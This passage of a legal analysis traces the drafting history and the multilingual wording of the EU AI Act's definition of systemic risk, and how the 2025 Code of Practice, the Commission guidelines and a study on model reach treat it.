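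This explains why the enacted Article 51(1)(b) refers to an impact in point (a) although point (a) contains none. In November there was one, in the criterion on reach. The negotiators then removed that criterion, which left the word "impact" with nothing to refer to. Later editors corrected the cross-reference but did not fix this. A lawyer for the Commission could use this history to argue that "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) means market impact through reach. A provider's lawyer would reply that the negotiators removed the reach criterion from the article on purpose.

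The drafting history supports the provider on one point. Eight days before the compromise, the Presidency proposed a rule under which reach was sufficient for classification. The negotiators removed it, so it is hard to argue that they meant popular models to be classified automatically. The history is less helpful to a provider whose model the Commission designates after an overall assessment, because reach and the presumption attached to it stayed in the list of criteria.

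The same compromise lowered the threshold for training computation from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which brought more models into the class on grounds of capability. The documents record both this change and the removal of the automatic reach criterion, but not what anyone conceded to get them, so it is only a guess that the Council accepted the lower figure in return for that removal.

The December compromise also contained a draft recital on systemic risk, most of which survives in the Act. The draft included the statement, still in *Recital 110*, that systemic risks increase with a model's reach. The drafters therefore wrote that statement to accompany the definition with "and with", and kept it unchanged when the definition changed to "or due to".

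### Where "its reach" and Recital 111 came from

In the November Article A(1), "its reach" could only mean the reach of the model, which was the subject of the sentence. In the December definition, the same words follow a plural reference to general-purpose AI models, so "its" most naturally refers to "risk". Read strictly, that definition was about how far the harm might spread. This reading is possible, but it would make the closing words about propagation at scale nearly redundant. A simpler explanation is that somebody copied the phrase from Article A(1) without adjusting the pronoun, and the change to "their" looks like a correction of that slip. This explanation also favours reading "their" as referring to the models rather than the capabilities, since the phrase was originally about the model.

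The two alternatives in Recital 111, high-impact capabilities or market impact due to reach, match points (a) and (b) of the November Article A(1), in the same order and nearly the same words. By 6 December point (b) was no longer in the article, and that day's compromise contained no such recital. The recital probably entered the text during the technical work of the following weeks. Either somebody had written it for the November scheme and nobody updated it, or the drafters wanted to keep in a recital an idea they had dropped from the article.

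Both explanations weaken the recital as support for the argument that reach is enough. Under the first, the recital describes a rule that no longer exists. Under the second, it was an attempt to introduce a rule that the negotiators had declined to put in the article, and a recital cannot do that. A defender of the recital can reply that Parliament and Council adopted it with the rest of the Act, and that Article 51(1)(b) still allows designation for impact. On that reading, the recital loosely describes designation by decision, so it would keep some meaning without restoring the old automatic criterion.

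### January 2024: two drafts with "and with"

Much drafting remained after the political agreement. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a copy from an Austrian law firm, reproduces the text as it stood at 17:11 on 21 January. The definition of systemic risk, by then numbered 44d, was the same as on 6 December and still contained "internal market", "its reach" and "and with". Many provisions in the draft have labels, such as "EP Mandate" or "Council Mandate", that show whose version the negotiators used. The definition has no label, which is consistent with the negotiators having written it in the final weeks.

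An unofficial version became public the next day. According to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), Belgium, which had taken over the Presidency, officially shared the final compromise text with Member States on 26 January. The definition had not changed in the meantime.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the explanation that the Presidency sent to the ambassadors with that text. The Presidency wrote that classification "will initially depend on the capability" and could happen in two ways. The first was through a threshold for training computation, now 10^25 operations, which was higher than the Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. The second was for the Commission to designate a model individually, taking account of criteria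 in an annex. The Presidency's examples of these criteria included the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, and reach measured in business users.

It is odd to describe a decision that takes reach into account as one that depends on capability. Perhaps the Presidency saw business users as indirect evidence of what a model can do, since developers tend to build on capable models, or perhaps it was summarising a long text in a hurry. Either way, the description is the best surviving evidence of what the governments believed they were approving, and it does not support the idea that reach could put an ordinary model in the class. The word "initially" leaves some room for change, but the only change the Presidency mentioned was to the computation threshold, which the Commission would have to keep up to date.

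The explanation did not discuss the definition of systemic risk. The definition was in point 44d, about a hundred pages into the document, and still used "and with". An ambassador would have had to find it there to learn whether harm was necessary.

| Text | What a systemic risk required | Role of wide use in classification |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency note, 17 October 2023 | no definition yet | enough for systems, unless the provider showed that wide adoption posed no specific risk |
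| Presidency note, 28 November 2023 | serious negative impact; reach not mentioned | enough for models, unless the provider showed that there was no systemic risk |
| Compromise text, 6 December 2023 | market impact due to "its reach, and with" a listed harm | one criterion for an individual decision |
| Drafts of 21 and 26 January 2024 | the same as on 6 December | one criterion for an individual decision |
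| Act as published, July 2024 | market impact due to "their reach, or due to" a listed harm | one of seven criteria for designation |

### The six months in which the wording changed

The ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February. A source told Agence Europe that the text had undergone few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). The Council would accept the compromise text subject to revision by the lawyer-linguists of both institutions, who check an agreed text for legal and linguistic consistency before its adoption.

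Three texts came between the January draft and the published Act, and the new wording must have entered in one of them or in the work leading up to it.

The Parliament voted on 13 March. The Council of the European Union (2024) recorded in a note on the vote that the plenary had adopted one compromise amendment, number 808, and that nobody had tabled another. The Council also assured governments in the note that the Parliament's position reflected what the institutions had already agreed.

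In April the Parliament issued a corrigendum, a document that corrects a text after a vote. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) described it as correcting errors in language and numbering and amending cross-references. Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) explains that the Parliament issued it because members had voted in March on a version that EU legal experts had neither translated nor validated. The members raised no objection to the corrigendum on 24 April, which was enough to approve it.

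The last of the three is PE-CONS 24/24, the text the Council of the European Union (2024) put forward for final adoption. A footnote near the beginning cites the Parliament's position of 13 March and leaves a blank for the date of the Council's decision, but does not mention the corrigendum, so the institutions evidently regarded the corrected text as the same position in tidier form. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July.

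The corrigendum is a plausible source of "or due to", because Agence Europe reported that legal experts validated the text after the March vote. This is weak evidence, since the lawyer-linguists may have begun editing the English text before March. A party to a dispute could date the change by comparing the definitions in the three texts, which are all public. The date would matter somewhat, because members of the Parliament voted for the words if they were already in amendment 808, but let them through without a vote if they first appeared in the corrigendum, which was supposed to correct errors.

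### The case that it was only a linguistic revision

The old sentence needed editing because it described one feature of the risk with a participle, "having", and the next with a preposition, "with", and it was unclear what "its" referred to. The other changes to the definition look like ordinary tidying. "The internal market" became "the Union market", the term used in neighbouring definitions such as "placing on the market" and "distributor". "Its" became "their", and the defined term "systemic risk at Union level" became "systemic risk".

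The editing also seems to have covered only Article 3, since Recital 111 and Annex XIII still have "internal market" and "its reach". A legislator who wanted to give reach a new role would have had good reason to check the other provisions that mention it, whereas an editor working through a list of definitions might not. "Internal market" and "Union market" both go back to a single phrase in the November draft, which supports treating them as the same market. The presumption at 10,000 business users therefore probably does bear on the market impact in the definition.

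The politics of early 2024 point the same way. Agence Europe reported that several Member States, including France and Germany, were arguing for lighter requirements on the most powerful AI systems in the weeks before the ambassadors' approval. Replacing "and" with "or" widens the definition, because a risk can then qualify on one ground where it previously needed both. A deliberate widening would have gone against what those governments wanted and would probably have caused an argument, but the record shows no opposition to the amendment or the corrigendum. However, the governments may not have noticed the change.

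### The case that somebody meant it

Grammar did not require "or". An editor who disliked "and with" could have written "and having", which repairs the sentence and keeps its meaning. Instead, somebody changed the logic twice, by replacing "and" with "or" and by adding a second "due to", which turned the negative effects from a separate feature of the risk into a cause of the market impact. Lawyer-linguists know that "and" and "or" have different legal effects, so it is hard to believe that one of them swapped the two for the sake of style.

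The change also made sense because the December wording, like Reading C, left out dangerous models with few users. That exclusion fit poorly with the examples in the recital that the negotiators had written to accompany the definition. Anyone who checked the definition against the recitals would have seen this problem and found an "or" in the recital on classification.

Both explanations may be partly right. A lawyer-linguist, whose job is to make the text consistent, may have concluded that "and with" was a mistake and corrected it to match what the rest of the Act seemed to mean. The lawyer-linguist would have considered this a revision within the mandate, but for providers it would still be a change of substance, because it enlarged the set of risks they have to assess. This account seems the most likely, though it is inferred from the edit alone and not from any statement by the people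 involved.

The published documents show the wording before and after the change, and at most could show the week it changed. They do not show who proposed the new wording or whether anyone in the Parliament or the Council considered its effect, so they cannot establish what was intended. The lawyer-linguists' working papers might, and EU law gives the public a right to request documents from the institutions. But a court would give little weight to an internal note unless the Act itself reflected it.

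### What the history does for each reading

A supporter of Reading C can argue that "and with" was the political agreement, that lawyer-linguists had no power to alter it, and that a court should therefore interpret the new words in line with the old. But the ambassadors' approval in February was not legislation. Parliament and Council adopted the text with "or due to", and the January draft bound nobody. They could also have restored "and with" when they amended Article 3 in July 2026, but they left the sentence alone. Drafting history can help a court choose between meanings that the enacted words allow, but Reading C would require the court to replace "or" with "and".

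The history is more useful in the choice between Readings A and B. In the December definition, market impact through reach and the listed harms were separate features of the risk:

S and (M and R) and N and P

If the reviser had only changed the "and" before the harms to "or", the result would be Reading B:

S and ((M and R) or N) and P

Under Reading A, the harms change from a feature of the risk to a cause of the market impact. The second "due to" makes that change in the English text, which favours Reading A if the reviser chose the wording carefully. If it was a clumsy attempt to tidy up "with", there is some reason to prefer Reading B, because nothing in the earlier drafts suggests that the negotiators wanted harm to health or fundamental rights to count only when it affected the market.

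Under either reading, the revised text still required a risk, but it no longer expressly required a listed harm when market impact came from reach. In October, and again in November, when wide use carried the most weight as a trigger, the Presidency would have exempted a provider that could show the danger was absent. This is a reason to think that whoever wrote "or due to" was not trying to make popularity a systemic risk in itself.

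## The clause in the authentic language versions, July 2024

The 2024 documents give no reason for the change from "and with" to "or due to", so any argument about the clause has to rest mainly on the enacted words. Those words exist in 24 equally authentic versions, and the translators could not preserve every ambiguity in the English. "Having" may describe a risk, a capability or a model, but a German or Spanish verb must be singular or plural, and a French past participle has a gender. The translations therefore resolve some of the ambiguities, but not always in the same way.

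The English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese versions all have "or" between reach and the listed harms, so none of them supports Reading C, which requires both. Any of the other 17 versions could still have "and". If only one did, it would probably make no difference, since in *Ferriere Nord* the Court refused to follow the Italian version, the only one with "and". If many did, the Court would have to decide by the Act's purpose and general scheme.

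The seven versions differ more on whose reach counts, what has the market impact, and what must be able to spread along the value chain.

### The German sentence

Ukrow, in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a legal commentary from the media authority of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, reproduces the German definition. After "ein Risiko" (a risk), it continues with four pieces in this order:

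1. "das für die Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft … spezifisch ist" (that is specific to the high-impact capabilities). This is S.
2. "und aufgrund deren Reichweite oder aufgrund … negativer Folgen" (and because of their reach or because of negative consequences). This is R or N.
3. "erhebliche Auswirkungen auf den Unionsmarkt hat" (has considerable effects on the Union market). This is M.
4. "die sich in großem Umfang … verbreiten können" (which can spread on a large scale). This is P.

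The verb of a German subordinate clause normally comes at the end, after the phrases that belong to it, so everything between "und" and "hat" belongs to "hat". Those words contain two "aufgrund" phrases and one object, the effects on the market. The German text therefore makes reach and harm two possible causes of one market impact, which is Reading A.

In the German sentence, "aufgrund" (because of) governs the negative consequences, so they can only be a reason why the risk has effects on the market. This does not fit Reading B, which treats a listed harm as enough without any market impact. For that reading, the harm would need its own verb, which a drafter could easily have supplied by writing "oder negative Folgen hat" (or has negative consequences).

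"Deren" (their) can refer to the capabilities or the models, but not to the risk, because "Risiko" is neuter singular and would need "dessen". German writers usually use "deren" to refer to the nearest suitable noun, here the models, but this is a habit of style and not a firm rule.

The last piece is plural, so it cannot describe the risk either. It most naturally describes the market effects, which come before it with only the verb in between. It could also describe the negative consequences, but those are further away and inside a phrase about causes. If the market effects are what must be able to spread, P is still necessary in every case, because Reading A always requires a market impact.

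### One "due to" or two

Most of the other versions lack the English comma after "reach", on which Reading B depends, and some do not repeat "due to" either.

The French text (European Union, 2024) has "en raison de leur portée ou d'effets négatifs" (because of their reach or of negative effects). "En raison" appears once and governs both causes. A supporter of Reading B could attach "d'effets" to "risque" instead, since "risque d'effets négatifs" (risk of negative effects) is ordinary French. But "risque" comes more than twenty words earlier, with no comma to suggest the connection.

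The same is true of the Italian text (European Union, 2024), "a causa della sua portata o di effetti negativi". Even that possibility is absent from the Spanish text, where the market impact is "debido a su alcance o a los efectos negativos" (due to its or their reach or to the negative effects), because the second "a" makes sense only with "debido".

The Portuguese text repeats "due to" but has no comma between the two causes ("devido ao seu alcance ou devido a efeitos negativos"; European Union, 2024). Repeating "due to" therefore seems to be a matter of style. With or without the repetition, the phrases give two causes for the same market impact.

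Only the Dutch text has both the comma and the repetition, in "vanwege hun bereik, of vanwege … negatieve gevolgen" (because of their reach, or because of negative consequences), so a supporter of Reading B can make the same argument from punctuation as in English. However, both causes are inside a clause, beginning with "die", that describes the capabilities or the models. The sentence returns to the risk only afterwards, with "en dat" (and that), so under Reading B the harms would have to describe the risk before the sentence returns to it.

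Reading A fits the grammar of all seven versions. Reading B is strained in most of them and hardly possible in German. Anyone who prefers Reading B therefore needs a strong argument from purpose and cannot rely on the comma in the English version.

| Version | Connective | "Due to" repeated | Whose reach | What has the market impact | What can spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | or | yes | capabilities' or models' | unclear ("having") | unclear |
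| German | oder | yes | capabilities' or models' | the risk | the market effects, less probably the harms |
| French | ou | no | capabilities' or models' | unclear ("ayant") | the risk |
| Spanish | o | no | probably capabilities' or models' | capabilities or models | the risk |
| Italian | o | no | the risk's | the risk | the risk, possibly the market impact |
| Dutch | of | yes | capabilities' or models' | capabilities or models | the risk |
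| Portuguese | ou | yes | probably capabilities' or models' | capabilities or models | the risk, possibly the market impact |

### The Italian "its reach"

The English, German, French and Dutch versions all use a plural possessive for "reach", so it cannot refer to the risk, which is singular. Spanish "su" and Portuguese "seu" don't show this, because each can refer to one owner or several. In both versions, though, the noun described as having the market impact is plural, and the possessive presumably refers to the same noun.

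The Italian text is the exception, because it appears to attribute the reach to the risk itself. It uses "sua" ("its"), whereas a plural owner would need "loro". This reading is easier to accept because "portata" can mean extent as well as reach. In Article 7, which concerns high-risk AI systems, the Italian text uses "portata potenziale" for the potential extent of a harm. The Dutch text uses "omvang" (extent) there and keeps "bereik" for reach. An Italian reader could take the definition to mean that a risk affects the market because the risk is extensive, not because the model is popular.

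This difference could change the result of a case. Suppose again that ten million people use a frontier model only to correct their spelling. If the model's reach counts, the provider has to account for a wide reach. If the risk's reach counts, the number of users is indirect evidence at best, and the provider can argue that hardly any of them use the capabilities that create the danger.

The provider would probably lose that argument. Annex XIII measures reach in business users, which makes sense for a model but not for a risk. The Italian "sua" is also alone among the seven versions, and the Court has given little weight to an isolated text. The translator may have kept the pronoun from the December 2023 draft, which had "its reach", or may have misread what "their" refers to in the English. Either way, the Italian does not show that the legislature meant to measure the extent of the risk.

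### Whether the risk or the model has the market impact

The German "hat" and the Italian "avente" are singular, so the risk has the market impact. The Spanish "tienen", Dutch "hebben" and Portuguese "têm" are plural, so the capabilities or the models must have it. The English "having" and the French "ayant" fit either reading. This conflict is harder to dismiss than the Italian "sua" because several versions support each reading. It affects both what the Commission has to prove and which risks a provider has to assess.

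The choice of reading mainly affects how early the Commission can prove its case. Suppose a company has just released a frontier model with few customers, but a large software firm will build it into its office programs next month. If the model must have the market impact, as in the Spanish version, the Commission has little evidence today. If the risk must have it, as in the German version, the Commission can argue that a risk concerns what may happen, so the expected customers count. Even the German version is not entirely clear on this, because its verb "hat" ("has") is in the present tense.

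In every version, the provider in this example can also argue that reach has to exist already. The words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" apply only to the negative effects. In German, for instance, the adjectives agree with "Folgen" and cannot describe "Reichweite". The legislature expressly allowed for foreseeable harm but did not mention foreseeable reach.

The effect on risk assessment is less obvious. The Portuguese text has no comma before "que têm", so the clause restricts the noun before it, and the nearest noun is "models". Read literally, a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of *those models that have* a significant impact on the Union market. The model must therefore have the market impact, while each risk only has to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and able to spread. In the German text, each risk must have a market impact of its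 own.

The table applies both versions to three risks, on the assumption that S and P hold for each of them.

| Risk | German: the risk has the impact | Portuguese: the model has the impact |
|---|---|---|
| An outage of a widely used model stops thousands of firms from trading | yes | yes |
| A widely used model demeans a minority, with no effect on the market | no | yes |
| A model with no market impact of any kind does the same | no | no |

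The middle row, which covers a popular model, is the important one. Under the Portuguese wording, slow damage to rights counts even when it doesn't affect the market. This is the result that makes Reading B attractive, and the Portuguese reaches it without changing how the words around the "or" are grouped. Reach would then matter more than it does in German, because once it has given a model a significant market impact, the model's other risks also fall within the definition. But there must still be a risk for the provider to assess.

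The Spanish and Dutch versions raise an additional difficulty because they have a comma before the relative clause. In both languages, such a comma normally makes the clause a comment. The definition would then refer to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, "which have" considerable effects on the Union market, as if all of them had such effects. The Commission would not have to prove any market impact, and the meaning of the "or" would not matter.

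The Court would probably not accept this reading. The long phrase about reach and harm would have no effect, and Annex XIII treats a high impact on the market as varying between models. The comma is more likely a careless copy of the one before "having" in the English version.

The choice between the singular and plural versions is closer. The English texts of Annex XIII and Recital 111 both attribute the market impact to the model, which supports the Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese versions. In favour of the singular versions, Article 3(65) defines a kind of risk, and Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks one by one, which is easier if the definition gives a test for each risk. The definition has to serve two purposes, and the plural versions seem more suitable for deciding whether a model belongs in the class, while the singular ones seem more suitable for deciding what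 its provider must then do.

The Commission could avoid the problem by relying on facts that satisfy all seven versions. The outage in the first row does so if the model is already widely used. Thousands of firms have come to depend on the model because of its capabilities, so it has an impact on the market because of its reach. The risk of an outage would itself affect the market, and that risk extends to all the firms that depend on the model, which satisfies the Italian version.

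### What has to spread along the value chain

In English, the words about propagation may describe only the negative effects. If so, the propagation condition does not apply when the impact on the market is due to reach. The other language versions mostly rule out this reading.

The French text shows most clearly that the clause describes the risk. The participle in "pouvant être propagé" is masculine singular and agrees with "risque", whereas the market impact is "incidence", a feminine noun, and the negative effects are plural. In Dutch, "en dat" likewise refers to the neuter noun "risico". Spanish has the singular verb "puede", whereas the market repercussions and the negative effects are both plural. The Italian and Portuguese verbs are also singular, so they could in theory describe the market impact, which is singular in both languages, but not the negative effects.

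In five versions, therefore, the harms cannot be what spreads, and in the German version they are unlikely to be. The Commission will probably have to show P even where it relies on reach. The German version requires the market effects to spread, rather than the risk as in French, but this difference will rarely matter, because a fault that passes from a model into hundreds of other companies' products will usually spread its economic effects too.

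The versions also differ slightly on how far the risk must be able to spread. The English and Portuguese refer to the value chain, while the German, Spanish, Italian and Dutch refer to the whole chain ("gesamte", "toda", "intera", "hele"), and the French has "tout au long de" ("all along"). A provider could argue that a risk which stops at the first group of business customers is not enough. The wording gives this argument some support, but the definition requires only that the risk can spread that far, not that it already has.

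Article 3(68) makes it hard for a provider that offers its model only through its own chatbot to argue that it has no value chain. In the European Commission's English text, a "downstream provider" is one that integrates a model into an AI system, even if the model is its own and "vertically integrated". The Dutch term is "aanbieder verder in de AI-waardeketen", or "provider further along the AI value chain". A company that builds a chatbot on its own model therefore occupies two places in the chain, and its users come after both. Because this chain is short, a risk can easily spread along all of it.

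### Harm and the size of the market impact

None of the translations supports treating a wholly beneficial market upheaval as a systemic risk. All seven define systemic risk as "a risk", and Article 3(2)'s general definition of risk refers to harm in German ("Schaden"), French ("préjudice") and Spanish ("perjuicio"), as it does in English.

The adjectives for the market impact do not help much either. German has "erhebliche", French "significative", Spanish "considerables" and Dutch "aanzienlijke", all of which describe size. In these versions, as in English, only the effects on health, rights and the other interests are "negative", so the absence of that word before the market impact is not peculiar to the English text.

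Article 3(49) gives some support to the view that the harm in a risk need not be a listed one. Its definition of "serious incident" includes serious harm to property or the environment, neither of which is named in the definition of systemic risk. The German text uses forms of "Schaden" in both Article 3(49) and the definition of risk. The French and Spanish texts use "dommage" and "daños" for damage to property but "préjudice" and "perjuicio" in the definition of risk. A provider might argue that "préjudice" must mean something different from "dommage". That argument would help the provider little in the outage example, because "préjudice" is an ordinary French legal word for a loss, including a financial one.

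The lists of harms differ slightly. The Dutch text refers to "de gezondheid" (health), where the others refer to public health. Read alone, it could cover injuries to individual users that would never amount to a public health problem. The Italian text lists four interests instead of five because it does not mention public security separately. "Sicurezza" can mean both safety and security, so the translator may have thought one word was enough. However, the Italian version of Article 3(45) uses "sicurezza pubblica".

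These differences could matter in a dispute about whether a particular harm is on the list, but not in a case based on reach. Even in a dispute about harm, they would rarely be decisive, because every version contains the broad phrase "society as a whole".

### Corrections after publication

This section compares the wording as of July 2024. The EU can later correct one language version by a corrigendum without changing the others. This sometimes takes a long time, as it did with the Dutch rule on tethered calves. The consolidated texts on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, are a convenient place to check for such changes. In the Swedish consolidated text (European Union, 2024), for example, a "B" marks passages from the original act, and a "C" would mark passages from a corrigendum. Anyone who relies on "sua" in Italian or the plural "können" in German needs to check for a later correction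 in that language.

A corrigendum replacing "sua" with "loro" would bring the Italian into line with the English, German, French and Dutch, and would only confirm the result the Court would probably reach anyway. Replacing the plural verb in Spanish, Dutch or Portuguese, or turning "or" into "and", would be more serious because it would change which risks a provider has to assess. A provider could fairly object that such a change was a new rule rather than the correction of an error.

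## How the Code of Practice and Commission studies treated reach in 2025

The duties on systemic risk took effect on 2 August 2025, so companies and officials had to apply Article 3(65) before any court had interpreted it. Their most detailed guide was the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code, whose safety and security chapter dates from 10 July, turns the definition of systemic risk into steps that a company can follow.

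The Code does not settle which models belong in the class. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, states that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts or update the criteria for classification. The Code's glossary accordingly limits the word "model" to models already in the class. The Code can still show which risks its drafters thought the provider of such a model has to look for.

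### How a company identifies a systemic risk under the Code

Measure 2.1 requires the company to compile a list of risks its model could pose, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. The company must also treat four specified risks as systemic whatever that analysis shows: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

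In Appendix 1.1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues list five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These match the harms listed in the Act, in the same order. No type covers risks that matter only because of a model's reach. But the examples under the five types are broad and include risks to "economic security". An outage that stops thousands of firms from trading is therefore probably a risk to a listed interest under the Code, though the Act itself leaves this open.

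Appendix 1.2.1 sets out three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, each with a reference to Article 3(65):

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. "The risk has significant impact on the Union market".
3. That impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code of Practice lists reach among six contributing characteristics. A risk is "reach-dependent" if it increases with model reach. The other five are that the risk grows with capabilities, materialises quickly, sets off further risks, is hard to reverse, or needs only a few people to trigger it. A risk that one person can trigger may have little to do with the number of users, so the Code evidently does not assume that every systemic risk has all six. Reach has the same role as in Recital 110, where it makes a danger larger.

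Appendix 1.3.3 again lists the number of users, this time as a possible source of risk. This count covers business users and end-users, including people who use the model through another company's product, whereas Annex XIII refers only to registered users. The glossary also includes widely used versions of a model in the assessment, so a company cannot examine only its most advanced version and ignore the cheaper one that most of its customers use.

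Signatories to the Code also accept that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. A signatory would therefore struggle to argue in its risk assessment that only existing users count, although the wording of Article 3(65) allows that argument.

### Which reading the Code fits

Taken together, the five types and the three essential characteristics amount to this test:

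Code = S and M and N and P

The test does not include R because the Code requires a market impact but does not specify its cause. The table compares this test with the three readings for risks where S and P hold.

| Risk | Code | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed harm with market impact, few users | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Listed harm with market impact through reach | yes | yes | yes | yes |
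| Listed harm with no market impact | no | no | yes | no |
| Market impact through reach, no listed harm | no | yes | yes | no |

The wording on market impact fits Reading A best. It conflicts with Reading B, under which a listed harm needs no market impact. Reading C conflicts with the Code in the top row, which includes dangerous models with few users. The Code differs from Reading A only in the bottom row, and almost no real cases fall in that row if economic security counts as a listed interest.

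A provider could still cite Appendix 1.1 against the idea that reach is enough, because the appendix states that the five types apply for the purpose of Article 3(65). The Commission would reply that the Code was never meant to define the Act's terms, and that the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The four specified risks also weaken the objection that Reading A makes the danger of a nerve agent depend on its effect on the market. A signatory never has to assess that effect, because the Code already classifies the risk as systemic. Market impact still matters for slow damage to rights, because a model that demeans a minority without affecting the market would fail the second essential characteristic.

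That result depends on the words "the risk has", which attribute the market impact to the risk rather than the model, as the German and Italian versions of the Act do. The third characteristic also matches the German version, because it is the impact that must spread. The Code officially exists only in English, according to the Future of Life Institute, which hosts a copy, and the match may well be a coincidence.

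### The third draft and the dispute over "specific to"

Röttger and colleagues examined the previous draft, published on 11 March 2025, for their study of reach. They report that its list of risks drew on the same passages of the Act that they cite, and mentioned reach as a pathway to "significant impact". The final text mentions no pathway. This does not necessarily change the meaning, because the second characteristic refers to Article 3(65), which contains both causes.

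Samwald and colleagues also tell signatories to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by looking to the definition of systemic risk and to the general definition of risk in Article 3(2). Reading the two definitions together counts against treating purely beneficial reach as a systemic risk.

In spring 2025, the public argument was mostly about the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code's third draft singled out four risks for mandatory assessment, and its drafters said they had "sharpened" the list to fit this requirement. The draft put risks to non-discrimination and democratic processes on a secondary list for companies to consider.

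The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected to the draft in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the draft set two tests, because a model could be in the systemic-risk class and its provider could still ignore every risk that older models also pose. CDT said the drafters should have considered the scale on which the most advanced models affect people, because the Act links systemic risk to reach as well as capabilities.

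CDT also cited research in which larger language models showed more prejudice against African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. This argument fits the text better than the argument from scale, which would require the drafters to relax S, because the research suggests that some discrimination already satisfies S. However, it applies only to the most advanced models, not to popular models of ordinary ability.

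The drafters had already argued that other laws, including the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, deal better with these risks. CDT pointed out that the Act's relevant duties cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The final Code is closer to CDT's position. Non-discrimination and democratic processes are now among the examples that every signatory must draw on when it compiles its list, but either kind of risk must still meet the first essential characteristic.

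The Commission's own explanations changed in the same months. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), from December, included "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" among its examples of systemic risk. Both this version and the March version state that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, but the March version left out discrimination and disinformation, the examples that best illustrated this claim. It kept chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

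### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Paragraph 25 quotes Article 3(65) in full but does not discuss the "or". Paragraph 5 describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to have a significant impact on the Union market, but mentions neither reach nor the listed harms.

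The European Commission comes closer to an interpretation in its page of answers about the guidelines, where it writes that a model above the threshold for training computation could affect the Union market "due to its reach or potential negative effects" on the listed interests. A single "due to" applies to both causes, as in the French text of the Act, which matches the grouping in Reading A. This is weak evidence, because whoever summarised the definition for the public may not have considered other readings.

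The sentence is also odd because the amount of computation used to train a model does not show how many people will use it. The Commission seems to assume that a very capable model will affect the market either through its reach or through its actual or foreseeable negative effects. If so, it does not expect to prove market impact separately for each model above the threshold.

Paragraphs 34 and 35 concern a provider that notifies the Commission of such a model but argues that it presents no systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the provider can succeed by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. Paragraph 35 lists the evidence to send, including benchmark results, the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training data and techniques, and the tools it is likely to use, but does not list the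 number of users.

On this reasoning, a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk, however popular it is. The reasoning also excludes the broader view that S describes a *kind* of risk, which a model without those capabilities may also pose. On that view, a provider that proved its model lacked high-impact capabilities would not yet have proved that it posed no systemic risk.

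Yet the guidelines also allow for designation of a model with "an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities". They add that the Commission may designate a model under Annex XIII even after accepting the provider's arguments. Suppose that a company trains a model above the threshold, shows that the model lags well behind the best, and has it removed from the class. A year later, 50,000 business users in the Union have registered for it. The presumption of market impact in Annex XIII now applies, but the Commission would have to explain how a model that still lacks high-impact capabilities can present a risk specific to them. It could say that the model has improved, or that Article 51(1)(b) is an independent basis for classification. The guidelines do not specify which explanation is correct.

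They also give little help to a company that admits its model has high-impact capabilities but denies that the model presents a systemic risk. The Commission rules out the argument that safety measures have removed the danger, because a model with mitigations still poses the risks that its provider must keep mitigating. It does not say whether a company could rely on a small user base or the absence of a listed harm. The answer depends on whether one adopts Reading A, B or C.

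### How Röttger and colleagues define reach

The Joint Research Centre set up a pool of 15 outside experts in September 2024 to advise on these rules. The work produced six studies, including one on reach by Röttger and colleagues, published on 10 October 2025. That study is the fullest account so far of how an authority could use reach to classify a model. The Centre's editors state that it gives its authors' opinion and should not be taken as the Commission's position, though CADE's news article *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* presents the proposal as the Centre's own.

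Röttger and colleagues count the people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, a developer who connects software to the model, and an employee who uploads documents for analysis. It excludes someone who reads an article the model wrote or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Röttger and colleagues argue that without this limit, almost every internet user would be within reach of the major models and the measure would be useless.

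The definition suits the danger they describe, in which a model selects and frames information for its users and slight shifts in belief add up across millions of them. One of their examples is a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. Another is a model that reproduces gender stereotypes when it helps with creative writing.

These harms don't require frontier capabilities, because any reasonably capable language model can be biased. They don't require bad intentions either, because they come from ordinary use. According to the study, risks from reach are probably less severe than risks from dangerous capabilities, and "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but these harms are almost certainly happening already. Because Article 3(2) combines probability with severity, a likely but moderate harm can still be a serious risk. The study presents no measurements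 of how far popular models have changed anyone's opinions, so its claim that the harms are already happening rests on reasoning about scale.

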